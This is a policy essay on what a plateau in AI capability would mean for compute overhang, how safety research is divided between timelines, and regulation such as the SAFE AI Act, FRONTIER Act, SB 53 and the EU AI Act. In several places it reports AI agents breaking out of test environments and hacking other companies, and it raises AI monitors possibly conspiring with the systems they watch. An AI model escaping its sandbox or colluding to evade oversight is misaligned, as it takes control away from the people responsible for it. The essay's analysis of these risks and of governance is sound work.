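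Limits on what an agent can reach would also still work if AI were built by a different method. A test environment with no internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whatever kind of AI was being tested. Monitoring by other AI systems is less certain to keep working, because it assumes the systems won't conspire.

General theory about goal-seeking systems should remain useful, although researchers have few ways to check it before such systems exist. Defenses in the outside world are the safest choice. A vaccine factory or a well-secured hospital network is useful whichever method produces the next AI, and also if the threat is a natural virus or a human hacker.

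### Overhang and how a plateau might end

A plateau can make the eventual breakthrough more dangerous by creating an overhang. This is a stock of resources, such as chips, that current methods can't turn into greater ability but a better method could use immediately. In Leicht's hypothetical, today's language models arrive when computing is already 100 times cheaper, so developers scale them up much faster and have less time to find their dangers.

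The size of the overhang depends on how fast compute grows during the plateau. The last column of the table shows how many years it would take to add the same amount at today's rate of 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Growth over ten years | Equivalent at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | About 9,500-fold | 10 years |
| 1.4-fold | 29-fold | 3.7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 14-fold | 2.9 years |
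| None | None | None |

The increase in the top row would need far more electricity than the world is likely to spare, but better chips alone could roughly deliver the increase in the 1.4-fold row. A realistic overhang is therefore closer to three or four years of growth at the present rate than to ten, though all of it would be available as soon as the new method worked.

Byrnes's view of the brain makes the overhang look larger. He estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good AI chip, and thinks a general AI might need no more compute than GPT-4 did, possibly far less. If he is right and one H100 could run one human-level mind, the world already had enough hardware in January to run 15 million, and 14 times as much could run about 200 million. His estimate is uncertain, and the first version of a new method would surely waste much of the hardware.

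Leicht also describes an overhang of adoption. The faults of early chatbots did little damage because few people depended on them. By the end of a ten-year plateau, companies would have connected AI to their accounts, records and machinery, and employees would be used to trusting it. Companies could switch those connections to a new system within days, even if it had faults that its developers had not yet found. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would therefore offer much less protection than it did with early chatbots.

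One argument against a sudden end to the plateau is that new methods take a long time to mature. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT came out more than five years later, after many people had improved the method in small steps. Investors who had lost money on AI might also have stopped buying chips, and an old stockpile would be worth little because AI chips become obsolete within a few years. The remaining chips would be busy serving customers and might not suit the new method.

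Training models to reason step by step produced benefits much faster than the transformer did, because it improved existing models. The transformer needed new models, new software and much larger training runs. A plateau would probably end quickly if the missing idea could be added to existing systems, and more slowly if it required replacing them.

Nobody can know in advance which kind of idea it will be. A quick end to the plateau deserves more preparation, because there would be no time to prepare once it began. Useful steps include tests for abilities no current system has, and a way for companies to disconnect a new model from important systems until somebody has checked it. These steps cost little compared with the computing power they would protect.

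### Dividing effort when the timeline is unknown

When direct research has diminishing returns, a simple rule is to divide it between short and long timelines in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose safety researchers have 100 researcher-years to allocate, nobody will join them later, and general AI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2036. If each doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success on either problem, the best split is 75 researcher-years preparing for general AI by 2036 and 25 preparing for it after that.

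But more people would join if AI took longer. Suppose they would add 300 researcher-years to the later problem, and today's researchers spend all 100 of theirs on the soon problem. The value of one extra researcher-year is then proportional to 0.75 / 100 for the soon problem and 0.25 / 300 for the later one, or one-ninth as much. On these numbers, today's researchers shouldn't spend any time on a later problem that later researchers could work on just as well.

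Work that leads to more research later can still be worth doing now. A year of teaching would match a year of direct research on the soon problem if it led to nine extra researcher-years later, which one good student could supply over a career. Some experiments also can't wait, such as recording how a model's behaviour changes over years of use. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

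The rule is only as reliable as the estimates put into it, and the relevance of today's work is especially hard to estimate. Cotton-Barratt later planned to do so by looking at how well people had foreseen the right precautions against past problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*. For now, most safety researchers could reasonably work on the systems of the next few years, and perhaps a fifth on teaching, theory and tests that don't depend on present methods. Defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics deserve a separate and much larger budget, since the people who build them are mostly engineers and health workers and their work is useful on every AI timeline.

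The division should change with the evidence. If METR's time horizon on a fixed set of tasks failed to double for two years, a long plateau would become much more likely, and more researchers should move to long-term work. Many could make that move because, as Forethought points out, work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. Moving the other way would be harder, because a field that had prepared only for the 2040s could not produce experienced engineers within months if general AI turned out to be a year away.

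## What a plateau would do to the chances of regulating AI

Laws and treaties take years to write, while the AI they cover changes within months. A plateau would give governments time to catch up, but it might also end the alarm that motivates them to regulate. Two ideas from policy studies help judge which effect would be stronger.

### Policy windows and the dilemma of control

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that big policy changes happen when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. One opened for American drug regulation in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by mid-1962 his reform bill was in trouble. That summer the public learned that thalidomide, a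 sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed a tougher bill in October, and since then drug companies have had to prove that new drugs work.

A window for regulating AI can close because alarm fades, sympathetic officials leave office, or people think a new law has dealt with the problem. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the AI policy window "feels wide open" and warned that a weak draft bill Anthropic was showing to lawmakers could close it.

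Kingdon's first two conditions were in place by then. AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer, and a Republican and a Democratic senator were jointly pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

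David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. During a plateau, officials could learn more about AI's harms because they could study the same systems for years. But firms would go on connecting AI to their records and machinery, so changes would keep getting more expensive. The best time to regulate would therefore be the first few years of a plateau.

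### What governments could do with the time

Many proposed rules depend on tests that nobody has developed, and a plateau would allow time to develop them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The European Commission had a similar problem in November 2025, when it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, a test that takes three years to develop may be out of date by the time it is finished, but in a plateau it would still suit the systems on sale.

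Governments also need people who understand AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that technical expertise, forums for international coordination and the ability to evaluate AI systems are worth paying for whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different method. Leicht likewise would rather build up regulators' capacity than write a fixed set of rules. An investment crash might make hiring easier, since it would leave many engineers looking for work.

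Treaties would probably benefit most from the extra time. Diplomats set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The convention has detailed inspection rules, and inspectors have since confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states declared. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 took about three years to negotiate and has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

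An AI treaty would need inspectors who could tell what another country's data centers were doing without learning its secrets. A plateau of ten years might be long enough to work out how to do this. Less ambitious measures can come sooner. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

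Countries also give up less when they ban something that nobody has yet. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had done. If AI progress had stalled, countries would likewise seem to give up little by banning superintelligence.

### Why they might waste it

Leicht expects a plateau to make policymakers complacent. With few new abilities in the news, they would feel less need for rules, and companies would ask them to remove existing ones to restart progress. People might also conclude that the earlier warnings were false and stop listening to the people who gave them. Even without a plateau, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and warned that they could divert resources from more certain problems.

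This has happened on a small scale. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in November after seeing no strong evidence of it. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous.

A confident warning damages an adviser's credibility more than a hedged one if it turns out wrong. Suppose a minister trusts two advisers equally. One says general AI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2036, and the other says 98%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the odds that the first adviser is the better forecaster become 12.5 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 25% chance and the second only 2%. If it does arrive, the odds favour the second adviser by only 1.3 to 1. An overconfident adviser therefore risks losing much more credibility than they could gain, which supports Leicht's advice to hedge predictions and mention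 plateaus openly.

A plateau would be good evidence against some fears, such as an imminent runaway in AI research, but little evidence against the risks of hacking or biological weapons, where existing systems already pose a danger. Advocates who had kept these claims separate would find it easier to keep their audience.

Companies would also have more reason to resist rules. A developer that can't sell a better model has to compete on price, so the cost of an audit matters more. If it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers, it can also warn politicians that regulation might bankrupt it. But Sarma and colleagues note that compliance costs can favour large firms over start-ups, so the biggest developers might support rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

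### What happened after earlier alarms faded

In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous new germs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules in 1976 for the research it funded. The next year members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills, many of which would have extended such rules to private companies. Further research suggested that the danger was smaller than feared, and none of the bills passed. The NIH relaxed its rules several times but kept them for decades, along with the local safety committees they required.

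California passed an AI law during a lull in excitement about the technology. In September 2024 its governor vetoed a strict safety bill, then asked a group of experts for advice. A milder bill, SB 53, drew on their report, and the legislature passed it in September 2025, a month after the disappointment over GPT-5. The bill succeeded despite the lull because the proposal was ready and the governor was willing to sign it.

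Governments can also drop a measure while AI is advancing quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

In these cases, fading alarm hurt pending bills most. Existing rules lasted longer because repealing them also takes effort. Executive orders are an exception, since a new president can cancel them with a signature.

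### Which measures would survive

The table applies this to the main measures open in December 2026. The last column is a judgment, which for the bills assumes a plateau begins before Congress votes.

| Measure | What it mainly depends on | Prospects in a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Public concern | Poor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incidents for support, compute and spending thresholds for coverage | Fair, but it would cover fewer models over time |
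| MONITOR Act (bill) | Public concern | Poor to fair |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Incidents and expert warnings | Fair |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (bill) | Fast progress in automated research | Poor |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Compute and revenue thresholds | Good |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (in force) | A compute threshold that officials can go beyond | Good |
| UN framework (proposed) | Public concern | Poor by the deadline, fair later |

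#### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord has no capability threshold and no legal force. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding", and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

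*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed on. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If public concern faded, a company could let its commitments lapse without a legal penalty. The auditors would be the most likely to object, since they would lose customers.

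#### The American bills

Supporters of the American bills often cite incidents. Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, one of its backers cited a breakout from that week (Office of Rep. Obernolte). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards, citing the summer's incidents, whistleblowers and rising public concern (ARI, 2026).

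Incidents would continue during a plateau, because current agents can already cause them and more firms would be using agents. But people can get used to incidents. The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed the personal data of about 147 million Americans, and eight years later Congress had not passed a general data-security law.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A plateau would mean fewer important releases to approve, so the system would be easier to run but harder to justify.

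The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues see its biggest weakness as the 18 months before most of its measures take effect, but that delay would matter much less in a plateau.

The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, its high compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous frontier model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, but could not use that power on a model below the threshold. The regulator would have explicit authority only to raise the threshold,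 so it could not lower it to cover models trained with fewer operations.

Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments assumed larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as developers were turning to other methods. A plateau would make a fixed compute threshold less useful each year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take less than 10^26 in a little over two years.

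The same version of the FRONTIER Act would require a permanent outside verifier only for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years and had revenues above $5 billion. A company whose three-year spending fell from $15 billion to $9 billion after a crash would no longer need one, although its models would be no safer. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final thresholds could differ.

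The case for the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act depends most directly on fast progress. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the speed of automated AI research. The bill would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors. A plateau would remove much of the bill's appeal, although this tracking could give the first warning that the plateau was ending.

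#### Laws already in force

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but state officials must review its definitions every year and recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Congress could weaken SB 53 more than a plateau would. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, but none of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws.

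Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, so the law could still cover dangerous models if they came to need less compute. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents had escaped from tests. The Commission can use these powers without another vote, but the delay proposed in 2025 shows that governments can weaken a law before it takes full effect.

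#### The UN framework

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Its success depends on governments staying worried about AI. Even if they do, a year is very short compared with the twelve it took to negotiate the chemical weapons treaty. If a plateau began in 2027, countries would probably miss the deadline, but if they kept negotiating, they would have time for a treaty with inspections.

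### Keeping AI as a tool on purpose

Governments or companies could also cause a plateau deliberately. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers might avoid the main dangers of advanced AI by building "tool AI". He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A coding agent that works overnight would not count as tool AI, because it acts without asking. Tool AI is appealing because a system that only gives advice can't carry out a harmful plan by itself.

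Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that people can't judge advice they don't understand. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but an official might be unable to find the flaw in a thousand-page economic plan, so the official's approval would offer little protection.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a collection of specialized services instead of one general agent. One service might design a circuit and another test it, each with a fixed task, budget and deadline. None would need goals of its own that outlasted the task.

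Drexler's plan would limit what each system pursues, but it might not produce a plateau in capability. He expected some AI services to develop others, so progress could be very fast, and the services together might take over most skilled jobs. The market has also moved from specialized systems to general models that write both contracts and software. Companies can still apply his limits by giving a general model one task and access to only the files it needs.

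In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen explained why he expected tools to lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If an agent takes 200 actions in ten minutes to finish a task, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking adds 100 minutes. A firm that skips the checks can then finish eleven tasks in the time a firm that does them finishes one. Branwen also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to calculate, which data to collect and which experiments to run.

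Events have supported him on both points. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which fed the model's answers back to it and let it act on them. Anyone with access to a capable tool could turn it into a simple agent. Developers have since made large gains by training models to act and rewarding them for good results.

Laws can change which choice is cheaper, though. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 per task compared with a tool that a person supervises, but one task in a million ends in a break-in that does $10 million of damage. If the developer had to pay for the damage, as the SAFE AI Act might require, the expected cost would be $10 per task and the agent would still be cheaper. With one break-in per 100,000 tasks, the expected cost would be $100 and the supervised tool would be cheaper. Liability would therefore favour tools only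 where the damage that can be traced to agents costs more than the agents save.

### Caps and bans on general systems

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the main danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these. To prevent the combination, he proposed limits on compute, including a cap of 10^27 operations for training a model.

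Inspectors could probably detect a training run that exceeded a limit of 10^27 operations. If each H100 chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the limit in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips and a very large data center. But this limit is too high to hold AI at its present level, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth as much compute. A lower limit would be harder to police, especially as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a system that needed 290,000 chips today would need only about 3,600 after four years.

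A cap on pretraining alone would leave companies other ways to improve their models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. They could also use the time under the cap to find better training methods, which would add to the overhang.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to a November article in Reason. The case for acting this early is that nobody may be able to control a superintelligence once it exists. But the traits are hard to define. A broad list could outlaw models that people already use, which is Reason's main complaint, and a narrow list might miss the system that leads to superintelligence.

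Other proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei wants speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

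A limit on how fast AI capabilities grow needs an agreed unit of capability, and there isn't one. The same model could be within the limit on Epoch AI's index and over it on METR's time horizons. Human oversight is also hard to measure. A company could keep a person in charge of its automated research who approves everything the agents propose. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice this than a regulator who reads its reports.

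A country might also fall behind if it slowed down alone. Lifland and colleagues answer that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This effect would fade quickly, because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind and their developers might soon catch up with American models that had stopped improving. They could then keep improving through their own research, so only an agreement with China, backed by inspections, could keep the plateau in place.
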